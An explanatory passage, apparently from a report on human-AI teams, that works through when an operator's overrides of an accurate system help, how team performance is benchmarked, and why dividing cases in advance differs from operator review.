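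The more accurate a system is, the more precisely a weaker partner must pick out its errors to improve on it. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and an operator overrides ten of them. Overriding a wrong answer corrects an error, but overriding a right one creates an error, so she improves on the system alone only if more than five of her ten overrides are of wrong answers. If she chose at random, on average one would be. If the system were right 99% of the time, only one random override in 100 would correct an error, but she would still need to be right in more than half of her overrides.

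Comparing a human-AI team with the better of its two partners is a demanding test. Researchers identify the better partner after seeing the results, which slightly favours that partner if chance helped one side. Many workplaces also can't use the AI alone, even if it is the better partner, because they need an operator by law or as a fallback. A hospital that can't let software diagnose by itself will care more about how much the team outperforms people working alone.

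Most of the experiments also gave the person and the system the same case and let the person make the final decision. Very few assigned some tasks or cases to the system and others to the person in advance. Dividing the work this way relies on the organisation to find out beforehand which cases each handles better, rather than on the operator to spot each of the system's errors.
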